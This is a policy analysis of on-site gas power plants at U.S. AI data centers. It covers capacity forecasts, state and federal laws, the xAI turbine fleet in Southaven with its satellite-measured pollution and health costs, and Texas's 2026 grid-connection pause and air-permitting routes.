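### How much is planned and how much will be built

Trackers' totals range from 56 GW to 189 GW, partly because they count different things. The table also includes figures from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026), and DiChristopher and Staines (2026), who report estimates by S&P Global's energy analysts.

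| Tracker, 2026 | What it counts | Total | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February | 46 US data centers planning their own power | 56 GW | Not given | Not given |
| BloombergNEF, March | On-site gas at data centers worldwide, almost 90% of projects in the US | 114 GW planned | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| S&P Global, first quarter | 130 North American data centers planning on-site power | 186 GW | Not given | Not given |
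| Cleanview, June | 59 US data centers planning their own power | About 90 GW | About 1 GW | About 2 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, midyear | US gas plants mainly serving data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not included |
| BloombergNEF, August | 99 proposed US gas plants at data centers | 126 GW | Not given | Not given |
| Cleanview, autumn | More than 100 US gas plants at data centers | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

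Global Energy Monitor's total is the highest for gas because it includes all plants built mainly to serve data centers, even those not behind the meter. S&P's 186 GW measures the capacity of the data centers themselves, and on-site generation may cover only part of it. Totals for generating equipment also include spares, so they overstate how much computing the plants can support.

Cleanview's figure for capacity under construction rose from about 1 GW in June to nearly 16 GW a few months later. Some of this was probably real growth, since Thomas reported in October that construction had roughly quadrupled. But the June figure may also have been too low, because Cleanview began tracking individual generators in October and BloombergNEF had already counted 7.5 GW in March.

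Developers won't build most of what they have announced. About 30% of proposed American gas plants have reached operation in the past, Thomas told Axios (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming*, 2026). He expects 20% to 25% of the current pipeline to do so, because many projects depend on data centers that may not be built. At that rate, 38 to 47 GW of Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW would reach operation. S&P's analysts expect on-site plants to supply 22 to 32 GW of data center demand through 2030, about a quarter of the growth they forecast for North America. Nearly 21 GW was already running or under construction by autumn, so S&P's range looks reasonable even though some of that capacity is spare.

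Some of these projects have stalled over financing or permits. Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas can't raise money because it has no tenant. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant that most of its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft depends on. More than half of the data center gas projects that Martos tracks have not named a turbine or engine manufacturer. Martos lists local moratoriums among the reasons the buildout may fall short, so pauses can block on-site plants as well as encourage them.

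Day and Chediak used BloombergNEF's 126 GW figure to estimate emissions. If the plants ran at 60% of capacity, a typical industry rate, they would emit about 318 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or just over 20% of what the American power sector emits now. At full capacity, they would emit as much as a third of the sector's current total. The lower rate is probably closer for sites with many spare generators, because a plant running ten of its 14 generators would operate at 71% of capacity even if the computers it powers never slowed down.

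But those figures assume that developers build everything. If they build between an eighth and a quarter, a range that covers both S&P's forecast and Thomas's, the plants would add roughly 3% to 5% to power sector emissions. The net increase would be smaller if the developers would otherwise have joined the grid at once, because power stations elsewhere would have burned much of the fuel instead. If they would have waited five years, nearly all the emissions in those years are extra.

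### Rules that still apply, and laws that relax them

An off-grid gas plant still needs an air permit and any required state or local approvals, though xAI's use of temporary turbines led to a dispute over how far the Clean Air Act reaches. The plant also needs a gas supply, which gives officials another way to stop the project. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI with a planned 2.45 GW on-site plant. The rejection could delay the project by years.

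State utility law varies more. Several states have made it easier for companies other than the local utility to supply power to data centers. The table draws mainly on summaries by MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, and the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2026).

| State | Measure | Effect on self-supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | HB 15 | Removes barriers to large customers generating power themselves or through another company | Law, 2025 |
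| Utah | SB 132 | Lets large customers use another supplier if they can't agree terms with the utility within 90 days | Law, 2025 |
| West Virginia | HB 2014 | Allows data centers to use independent power in special microgrid districts | Law, 2025 |
| New Hampshire | HB 672 | Frees off-grid suppliers from rules on prices and renewables | Law, 2025 |
| New Mexico | Amendment to HB 93 | Eases the way for microgrids | Law, 2025 |
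| Kansas | HB 2664 | Would create a framework for private energy campuses | Introduced, 2026 |
| Maryland | SB 26 | Would exempt off-grid suppliers from most utility law | Died, 2026 |

A microgrid is a small power network that can run independently of the public grid. A 2022 West Virginia program let certain industrial sites use microgrids if the power was renewable. A 2025 law dropped that restriction and opened the program to data centers, according to Hogan Lovells' *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers*. It also took away local officials' usual authority over these projects. Residents near Davis, a tourist town, learned of a proposed gas plant from a legal notice in the newspaper, and the state approved its air permit over their objections.

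New Mexico's lawmakers may not have known that an amendment they approved in 2025 would make Project Jupiter possible. *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) reports that a bill to encourage microgrids failed that year, but its sponsor added a shorter version to another bill near the end of the session. Kristina Ortez, a co-author of the larger bill, thought the amendment would help hospitals, schools and fire departments. A lobbyist for one of Project Jupiter's developers had told a committee that the developer's work focused on solar power. Ortez said she realized only months later that the amendment had made the project possible.

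Maryland's failed bill would still have required off-grid suppliers to get the state certificate needed to build a power plant, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Public Utilities* (2026).

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *DATA Act of 2026* in January 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would exempt new off-grid electricity systems from federal regulation of prices, reliability, grid connections and mergers. The exemption covers only matters that FERC and the Department of Energy oversee, so the Clean Air Act would still apply. A system would lose the exemption as soon as it connected to the grid, even for backup, which makes the bill much less useful to the many developers who see on-site power as a temporary source until they can connect. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

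Supporters say the bill would let AI companies build quickly without passing costs to other customers. Fifteen conservative and libertarian groups have endorsed it for those reasons, according to Energy Central's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power*. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that utilities will probably oppose it because it threatens their revenue. Separately, the Senate has passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which could also affect behind-the-meter power, according to Vincent's *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (2026).

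### Would on-site gas keep household bills down?

The best quantitative evidence that gas plants near data centers can protect other customers comes from a model of the Texas grid in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added 371 announced data centers, with 38.9 GW of demand, and calculated the cheapest way to supply them in 2030. They compared letting companies build new gas plants only at existing plant sites with letting them also build beside the data centers.

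| Result | Gas at existing sites only | Gas beside data centers too |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission capacity, five-year average | 27.2 GW | 5.4 GW |
| Rise in household electricity cost, 2023 weather | 1.64 cents/kWh | 0.92 cents/kWh |
| Part of the rise from wholesale prices | 1.12 cents | 0.46 cents |
| Part from transmission charges | 0.52 cents | 0.45 cents |

For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the summer increase falls from $16.40 to $9.20. Nearly all of the saving comes from cheaper wholesale power. Transmission charges fall little because the network still needs extensive reinforcement, according to a separate, more detailed check.

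In the study by Zhou and colleagues, every data center takes its power from the grid and the gas plants beside them supply the grid, so the results do not cover behind-the-meter or off-grid supply. Most of the new plants in the model are combined-cycle units, which developers are struggling to buy. When the researchers made the local plants 50% more expensive, the cheapest plan went back to building 26.5 GW of new transmission. The study is therefore a good argument for locating power plants near data centers, but a weaker one for the expensive, inefficient generators many developers are installing.

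An off-grid data center can still raise household bills because its power plant competes with utilities for turbines and gas. S&P's analysts expect data center demand to push up gas prices in some regions.

Households may also miss out on lower bills when a data center stays off the grid. Much of the cost of lines and power plants is fixed, so a large new customer that pays more than it costs to serve can reduce everyone else's bills. In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, Pomerantz (2026), who directs a utility watchdog, argues for connecting data centers faster if they accept payment terms that benefit other customers. Pomerantz concedes that fair terms are hard to get. Alabama Power, for example, redacted the key figures in its data center contracts.

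### AI Now's proposed ban

The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Off-Grid and “Behind-the-Meter” Power Generation* recommends that localities ban these plants where they legally can. Governments would then approve data centers only where the local grid could supply them reliably. The institute objects that on-site power lets developers avoid investing in shared energy infrastructure. It would consider an exemption for data centers that bring their own renewable power, but warns that developers often deliver such power late or not at all.

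During a pause on grid connections, a ban on on-site turbines would leave developers to wait or go elsewhere. In the earlier example where a pause avoided only 10% of the pollution, a fifth of the stopped capacity had switched to on-site turbines. If a ban made that fifth wait, the pause would avoid 40% of the pollution. If all of that fifth moved elsewhere instead, the pause would avoid 16% of the pollution but prevent no more computing than it would without the ban.

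Developers facing a local ban on on-site gas could move to Texas or another state that still welcomes it. Local governments in West Virginia, where a ban would matter most, may be unable to impose one because state law has removed the authority they would need. Where the grid has room, forcing a data center to connect could raise household bills unless regulators also changed how they charge it.

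A law Delaware's governor signed in August 2026 requires data centers to generate their own "clean" energy, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation*. The requirement reduces the strain on the grid without encouraging gas plants, but developers who can't find enough land or equipment for clean power may build in another state.

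## Memphis and Southaven: a turbine fleet just over the state line

Elon Musk's company xAI powers data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines on both sides of the Mississippi state line. (SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, and the business now also goes by SpaceXAI.) The first data center, Colossus 1, opened in 2024, powered by portable gas generators. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued over the turbines xAI later ran in Mississippi, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI ran the Memphis turbines without permits too. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood, fought the pollution. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 that required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust.

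That same month xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, according to The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk’s xAI buys former power plant in Southaven* (2025). The plant is about a mile south of Colossus 2, xAI's second data center, then under construction just inside Tennessee. The first turbines arrived in Southaven on August 1, and a year later the state listed 69.

### What crossed the border

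AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* uses Memphis as its example of developers escaping local opposition. The institute says a data center project that met resistance there "was moved across the state line", citing a January 2026 news story about a $20 billion data center that xAI planned to build in Mississippi.

According to permits and court filings, however, Colossus 2 stayed in Memphis, on Tulane Road, and only its power plant went to Mississippi. The data center in the news story appears to be Colossus 3, which is an addition rather than a replacement. It stands just south of Colossus 2, and the permanent Southaven power plant will supply both, according to *Musk’s xAI Approved for 41 Natural gas Turbines in Mississippi* (Oladimeji, 2026). So xAI put its new power supply and its next expansion across the state line, while its computing in Memphis grew.

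It is harder to tell whether opposition drove that choice. The timing is consistent with that, since xAI bought the Southaven site about two weeks after the county issued its permit for Colossus 1. But the site was also attractive because it had housed a gas plant and was close to a data center that needed power. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, wrote that the city's industrial zone "became ideal for further expansion" once xAI had acquired the Tulane Road property, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). Opposition in Memphis may have made Mississippi more appealing, but there is no good evidence that xAI would otherwise have built the plant in Tennessee.

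No compute pause was in force in Memphis at the time, so the case shows how a developer can put its power supply across a nearby border, but not how often a pause would lead developers to do so. A construction pause in Memphis would have stopped Colossus 2, but a pause that covered only grid connections or new power plants in Tennessee would still have let xAI use turbines in Mississippi. In the formula for harm avoided, such a project would count toward *s*, the share that stays and generates its own power, even though its pollution came from another state.

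### How a power plant came to count as mobile

Mississippi's air rules exempt "mobile sources" from the permits that power plants need. On July 25, 2025, xAI emailed the state's environmental agency about using trailer-mounted turbines while it built a permanent plant. Four days later, in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, Whitlock (2025) accepted that the turbines were exempt as long as each stayed on its trailer and remained on site for less than 12 months. Whitlock, who headed the agency's air division, "implored" xAI to limit nitrogen oxides and fine particles because of the area's existing air quality, but did not make this a condition.

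The 12 months run separately for each turbine. In July 2026, Mississippi reached a settlement with MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that owns the site. The settlement, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), lists when each turbine arrived. There were 18 in August 2025 and nine more by early January. Another 42 came between late March and mid-July 2026, including nine in the last week before a July 15 cutoff for new turbines. Those last nine can run until July 2027. A site can therefore host a large power plant for nearly two years without an ordinary air permit, even if almost no turbine stays longer than a year.

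The federal government has its own category for temporary turbines, with a limit of 24 months. The category determines which emission standards apply, not whether a plant needs a permit. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a looser standard for temporary turbines than for permanent ones, partly because commenters had argued that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) was too complex for equipment meant to provide power quickly.

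The permanent plant in Southaven faces much stricter rules. In March 2026 the state approved 41 turbines there under the federal program for major new pollution sources. The table compares these rules with the county's permit for Colossus 1, using details from *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Concentrations are in parts per million (ppm) of exhaust.

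| Rule | What it covers | Nitrogen oxide control |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi's letter, July 2025 | Trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven, under 12 months each | Requested but not required |
| Federal standard, January 2026 | Temporary turbines nationwide, up to 24 months | Up to 25 ppm for eligible new gas turbines, no SCR needed |
| Mississippi's permit, March 2026 | 41 permanent turbines in Southaven | SCR, 2 ppm, continuous monitoring |
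| Shelby County's permit, July 2025 | 15 turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis | SCR, 2 ppm |

The exemption saved xAI a lot of time. The permit for the permanent plant took about seven months, and supply problems then delayed some of its turbines. By September 2025 xAI planned to have about 400 MW of mobile turbines on site. Seven months without that much power would mean losing $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion in revenue, based on Michael Thomas's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

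In the July 2026 agreement, the state accepted that xAI had broken no Mississippi permitting rules and let 13 of the 14 turbines with SCR stay past 12 months, until the end of 2026, because they could meet the permanent plant's limits. The agreement requires emissions tests only for those 14 turbines, the cleanest on the site. Environmental groups objected that the agreement would allow another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. The company said that under the agreement it would remove all 69 turbines.

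This route would also weaken a pause on environmental permits, because such a pause can block on-site power only if the equipment needs a permit.

### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued in April 2026 over the 27 turbines then on site. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250 tons at which a plant like this becomes a major source under the Clean Air Act. The group argues that the turbines are not mobile sources because they run only when parked, unlike cars and trains, which pollute as they move. Federal turbine standards already treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move while working, even on a trailer. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

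xAI replies that the turbines are temporary mobile units and that it relied on the state's letter. The federal government took its side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin later backed the request, according to Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*. The EPA had earlier ruled that turbines of this kind need permits, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

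Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on October 19 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Brown found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that the court did not have to follow that position, and that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air rules. The ruling lets the case proceed, but it neither settles whether xAI broke the law nor shuts down any turbines.

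The NAACP also asked in May for an order to stop the turbines while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, had listed no ruling after October's as of November 22. xAI has taken part of the dispute to a federal appeals court, where it said the military relies on its chatbot Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

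The Southaven plant has kept running during the legal fight, as the Greenidge bitcoin plant did in New York. If the case lasts until July 2027, all the temporary turbines may be gone before it ends, which would leave penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation as the main remedy. For a year of operation, the maximum would be about $45 million if the court treated the plant as a single violation, or about $1.2 billion if it counted 27 turbines separately. A $45 million penalty would hardly deter a company that could earn billions by starting sooner.

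### What satellites measured

The fleet's hourly emissions are not public. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, is 25 kilometers away, too far to detect the fleet's emissions. Qiang and colleagues therefore used two satellites that measure the gas in the lower atmosphere.

The first satellite instrument, TEMPO, takes hourly readings in daylight. For April to July 2026, the researchers calculated the difference between the amount of gas within 5 kilometers of the turbines and the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away. Compared with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025, this difference had grown by an amount equal to about 49% of the earlier average near the site (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 74%). In August and September, after more turbines had arrived, the increase was about 2.4 times as large.

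The second instrument, TROPOMI, passes overhead once a day but has a longer record. The researchers used it to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations across the country, adjusting for how much each location normally varies. Southaven's score for the spring and early summer of 2026 was 4.63, and no other location exceeded 1.82. The highest score at any location from 2020 to 2025 was 2.68.

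Several checks point to the turbines as the cause:

- The nitrogen dioxide rose as the fleet grew, and it spread downwind from the site.
- It built up near the turbines when winds were weak, a pattern that did not exist before they arrived.
- Two gas plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority are nearby, but it would take about 75 times their combined emissions to produce the increase.
- Construction work does not explain it either. The researchers found no such rise at a large data center site in Louisiana that was still under construction.

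About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, which the researchers define as the area where the increase from April to September was at least about a fifth of the earlier average near the site. Of these residents, roughly two-thirds live in Tennessee, three-quarters are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. AI Now was right on this point, because much of the pollution from the Mississippi plant reaches people in Memphis.

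The satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide in a column of air, so the level near the ground did not necessarily rise by 49%. The measurements probably understate the increase, because the software that processes them assumes a typical vertical distribution of the gas and does not account for the new source near the ground. The edge of the hotspot is also approximate, because it depends on a threshold the researchers chose and each TEMPO reading covers about 2 by 4 kilometers.

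### Estimated deaths and who bears them

To estimate deaths, Qiang and colleagues first calculated emissions from the number and type of turbines and from operating records for June 2026. The result was 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year, around five times the annual limit for all the permanent plant's turbines. Gas deliveries to the site imply a range of 181 to 309 kilograms an hour, which is consistent with the estimate.

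They then used InMAP, a simplified model of how pollution spreads and reacts in the air, to estimate a toll of about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Only 18% of the deaths occur in Mississippi, which authorized the turbines, while 35% occur in Tennessee and 47% in other states.

Most of these deaths occur outside the hotspot, and half of all of them occur more than about 150 kilometers from the site. The model counts deaths from fine particles that form over hours as nitrogen oxides drift away. People near the turbines breathe more nitrogen dioxide, which is linked to childhood asthma, but the estimate excludes its effects. It also excludes ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly, so the full toll is probably higher.

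The estimate depends on the model and health data used. A second model, AP4, gives 6.0 deaths a year, about 97% of them outside Mississippi. Using a more recent study of how fine particles affect death rates in American adults raises the InMAP estimate to 8.5. In both models, most of the harm falls in other states, but neither estimate is precise.

The fleet compares better with grid power than the hotspot suggests. Per megawatt-hour, its nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm as those from the power plants that would otherwise have run more. But the regional grid still relies partly on coal, which emits a lot of sulfur dioxide and soot when burned. When Qiang and colleagues included those pollutants, the fleet and the grid did about equal harm in their main model. That would put h_s, the relative harm of self-powered capacity, near 1 for overall health damage. With SCR on every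 turbine, h_s would fall below 1 in all of their models.

Southaven looks worse when compared with Memphis. Turbines without SCR produce 78% of the Southaven fleet's electricity and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. They emit about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.04 for the turbines with SCR, so the fleet's average is about 0.37. If xAI had installed only turbines that met the Colossus 1 permit, generating the same electricity would have produced about a ninth of the nitrogen oxides. But xAI might have needed longer to find that many turbines with SCR, which could have delayed some of the computing.

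### Why SCR pays over 30 years but not over one

A company pays for most of an SCR system at installation, while the health benefits build up for as long as the turbine runs. A regulator who considers only a turbine's time at one site will therefore count nearly all of the cost and little of the benefit. Qiang and colleagues calculated the benefit per dollar spent on SCR for new turbines, discounting future benefits and costs at 7% a year.

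| Period | Damage counted | Health benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All states | $0.18 |
| 2 years | All states | $0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years | All states | $1.49–1.62 |
| 30 years | Mississippi only | $0.27–0.29 |

The benefits of SCR on a new turbine cover its cost after about nine or ten years. The temporary rules allow a turbine to stay at a site for one or two years, so SCR fails a cost-benefit test at each site even though it would pass over the turbine's life. A state that counts only harm to its own residents would reject SCR even over 30 years. Federal rules already require states to curb some pollution that harms their neighbors, but SCR still isn't justified for a one-year stay, even counting deaths in every state.

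The 30-year result holds under several other assumptions. SCR systems release some ammonia, which also forms fine particles. If they release as much as the permanent plant's permit allows, the benefit falls to between $1.20 and $1.47 per dollar. With a 3% discount rate and no ammonia, it rises to between $2.11 and $2.37. The result assumes that the turbine keeps running for decades near a sizable population. If it later moved to a remote site or sat idle as a backup, it would do less damage, so SCR would be worth less.

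The turbines' owners expect to use them for a long time. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases turbines to xAI, spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts, but its initial contract for this data center lasts seven years. In South Australia, the state government installed nine similar turbines as an emergency plant in 2017. By 2022, private operators had moved them to two other power stations under 25-year leases.

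Cost is probably not the main reason developers leave out SCR. Its benefits exceed its cost over 30 years, and each gigawatt without it does about $38 million of damage a year, so SCR must cost less than $38 million per gigawatt per year, which is under 0.4% of the revenue Thomas estimates. Delay may matter more, since the NAACP reports that SCR was still incomplete in early January 2026 on some turbines due on site by mid-December. But seven of the first eight turbines in Southaven had SCR, so a company in a hurry can use it if it orders the right equipment.

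### Standards that follow the turbine

Running the cleanest turbines first would cut the estimated deaths by 20% to 34% without new equipment, according to Qiang and colleagues. They also suggest removing the cleanest turbines last. Under Mississippi's schedule, however, permission for all the turbines with SCR expires by the end of 2026, while many of the dirtier ones can stay into the following summer. Adding SCR to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the deaths, but a retrofit costs more than fitting SCR at the start and takes 12 to 14 years to recover its cost.

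Mississippi could also require turbines to meet the permanent plant's limits for every extension, or review the site as a whole instead of each turbine separately. Federal standards already count some replacement turbines together when deciding whether a use is temporary. These changes would close the gap in Southaven, but a company could still move the same equipment to a state with looser rules.

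Qiang and colleagues therefore recommend emission standards that apply to a mobile turbine wherever it runs, which would remove one advantage of putting a power plant just outside a stricter jurisdiction. The manufacturer or leasing company would fit SCR before the turbine first went into service, which would spread the cost over every site the turbine serves. Developers could still bring in power quickly.

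The federal government may be moving toward such a system. The EPA's January 2026 rule exempts portable turbines from the standards for stationary ones if they meet future standards for "nonroad" engines, the category that includes construction equipment. A proposed rule for nonroad turbines went to the White House for review in October. If it sets a limit of around 2 ppm, manufacturers would need SCR or something equally effective. If the limit is 25 ppm, many turbines like those in Southaven could probably keep running as they do now, with federal approval in every state.

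## Texas in 2026: a grid freeze that left off-grid projects open

For seven weeks in 2026, a large data center in most of Texas could not get approval to join the grid but could still get a permit for its own gas plant. Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals on August 3 and extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21. Texas is a more direct test than Memphis of whether restricting the grid pushes developers off it, because Memphis had no pause when xAI brought in its turbines. Switching to on-site gas should also have been easier in Texas than almost anywhere else, because the state has gas fields and issues air permits quickly.

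### The August order

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission oversees it. By August, ERCOT had requests to connect 474 GW, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. Governor Abbott told both bodies to audit every data center in the connection process before any moved forward, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Developers would have to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other nuisances.

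The order stopped work on Batch Zero, a first group of about 300 projects that ERCOT had planned to study together. ERCOT (2026) announced the same day that it would not send utilities its classification of these projects, which was due on August 7. It also stopped letting large data centers and crypto mines start drawing power. Through the end of the year, that affected 17 sites whose demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026).

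Far less than 474 GW was at stake. *Data Centers* (Shelley, 2026), testimony to Texas lawmakers for the advocacy group Public Citizen, put Batch Zero at about 100 GW. Utility Dive reported a BloombergNEF estimate that the pause affected 49.8 GW, about a fifth of the American pipeline. The research firm Enverus counted only about 12 GW of "high-confidence" data center demand in the whole queue. 5 GW of projects switching to on-site power could be a tenth of what the order stopped, based on BloombergNEF's estimate, or nearly half, based on Enverus's.

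### What the order left open

The law firm Foley & Lardner told clients that the order might not cover data centers outside ERCOT's area or those that made all their own power and never connected to its grid. Some 50 counties, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, are outside ERCOT's area, and the self-powered sites had no approval to wait for (Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*). According to ERCOT's presentation, medium-sized sites below Batch Zero's 75 MW threshold could also keep connecting as before.

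Shelley warned lawmakers in August that the pause could "perversely" encourage on-site gas plants. But state officials also wanted data centers to bring their own power. In June, Abbott had pledged to work with lawmakers so that data centers would add to the state's electric capacity, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). The August audit covered what generation each project was building on site. Later that month Abbott said on television that data centers "must not take power from the Texas power grid", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*. This makes the test harder to interpret, because a developer who chose gas that month might have been avoiding the freeze or following the governor's advice.

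Texas had also made its grid less attractive in 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 6. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) describes how the law lets ERCOT order large sites to cut their demand or run their own generators in an emergency. Draft rules under the law would make developers post $50,000 of financial security per megawatt. Hester argues that going off-grid had been a way to avoid the queue for a grid connection, and that the law gave developers a reason to leave the grid permanently because these rules do not apply to off-grid sites.

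Leaving the queue would cost a developer relatively little. Under the draft rules that Foley & Lardner describe, a project that withdraws pays the utility's costs so far and loses 80% of the remaining security. For a 500 MW data center, the lost security is at most $20 million of a $25 million deposit. A data center that size earns more than that in two days, by Michael Thomas's estimate of AI revenue. A developer could also keep its place in the queue while building a gas plant, and join the grid later.

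### How Texas approves a gas plant in three weeks

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the state's air permits. Hester compares the system to a ladder that a developer climbs only as high as its emissions require.

| Route | What it covers | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | The smallest sources, though banks of emergency diesel engines totaling over 150 MW can qualify | No individual notice or hearing |
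| Standard permit | Power plants that count as minor sources | No individual notice or hearing |
| Full review for major sources | The largest plants | Public notice, with a chance to ask for a hearing |

A standard permit is a set of conditions that TCEQ writes once for a whole class of equipment. The public could comment when the agency adopted the one for power plants in 2007 and when it added a version for gas engines in January 2025. A developer whose plant fits the conditions just has to register it, which can take only weeks, and the agency does not notify the neighbors. Hester cites an estimate that about two dozen of the roughly 130 gas plants proposed in Texas will take this route. Developers can also speed up their applications by paying a surcharge that funds overtime and outside reviewers.

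Misae Gas Power applied on December 23, 2025, to install 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW at a data center outside San Antonio. TCEQ granted the permit 22 days later, The Texas Tribune reported. The permit allows the plant to emit 133 tons of particulate matter and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year.

Hester says even a full review can go quickly, citing a 519 MW plant, evidently Misae, that was approved in three weeks. But federal rules require at least 30 days of public comment in a full review, so Misae more likely used a standard permit. Its emissions limits fit that explanation. The particulate limit is well below the 250-ton threshold for major sources that came up in Southaven, and the formaldehyde limit is about at the separate 10-ton threshold for a single hazardous pollutant.

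Misae did not get its permit unusually quickly. Griffin Bird of the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that tracks gas plants, told The Texas Tribune that many data center plants of up to 500 MW had received permits within a month.

Critics think some of these plants should have gone through the full review. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), a 2025 report by Bird's organization alleged that some companies understated their expected emissions so that large plants could use standard permits. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reported that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene first obtained minor permits of a kind more common at dry cleaners and auto body shops. The permits allow its turbines and generators to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The developer, Crusoe, told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup, although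 the permits allow continuous use.

Shelley says a company can also stay below the threshold by seeking permits for a site in stages, or by treating the gas plant and the data center as separate sources with separate owners. Shelley also objects to how Vantage Data Centers calculated annual emissions from its backup generators in San Antonio. When Vantage doubled the number of generators, it halved the hours each one would run in its calculation, so the total stayed the same. That would be reasonable if the permit made the hours a binding limit, but Shelley says the company didn't justify its figure.

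The biggest projects can't avoid the full review, which takes longer. Fermi America applied for permits for Project Matador in August 2025 and got final approval in February 2026. About 300 people submitted comments, according to Shelley, and TCEQ denied every request for a hearing.

The table lists some of the largest plants planned for Texas data centers, using Inside Climate News's summary of their permit documents.

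| Project | Planned equipment | Greenhouse gases per year |
|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch, Pecos County | 7.65 GW of gas generation | 33 million tons |
| Project Matador, near Amarillo | 90 gas turbines | 24 million tons |
| Kilby, West Texas | 17 gas turbines, 15 of them simple-cycle | 12 million tons |
| Westline 2335, Panhandle | 240 gas generators | 10 million tons |
| Roman Energy Center | 640 gas generators | 8 million tons |

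If GW Ranch ran at full power all year, its permitted emissions per megawatt-hour would be roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times the American grid average. That is close to the earlier estimate of 1.4 for h_s, the relative harm of self-powered capacity. But GW Ranch and Project Matador had their permits months before Abbott's order, so neither counts toward *s*, the share that switched because of the pause.

### Did developers switch?

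Suppliers of on-site power expected the pause to help them. Kodiak, Energy Transfer, Solaris and Atlas all expected uncertainty about the grid to increase demand for behind-the-meter power, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. Enverus, which has less at stake, also expected each extra day of uncertainty to move more developers toward on-site generation. These were forecasts, and none included a count of projects that had changed plans.

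However, Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, reported that a growing group of developers, including Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara, had publicly pledged to meet the governor's standards. By early November, 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions about their effects on communities. That suggests most wanted to keep their places in line for a grid connection, though answering a questionnaire takes little effort and doesn't stop a company from ordering generators too.

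In August, after the order, Amazon announced that it had acquired GW Ranch, which is designed to run without the grid. Amazon had probably decided to pursue the deal before the order, because buyers usually take months to negotiate a purchase that large.

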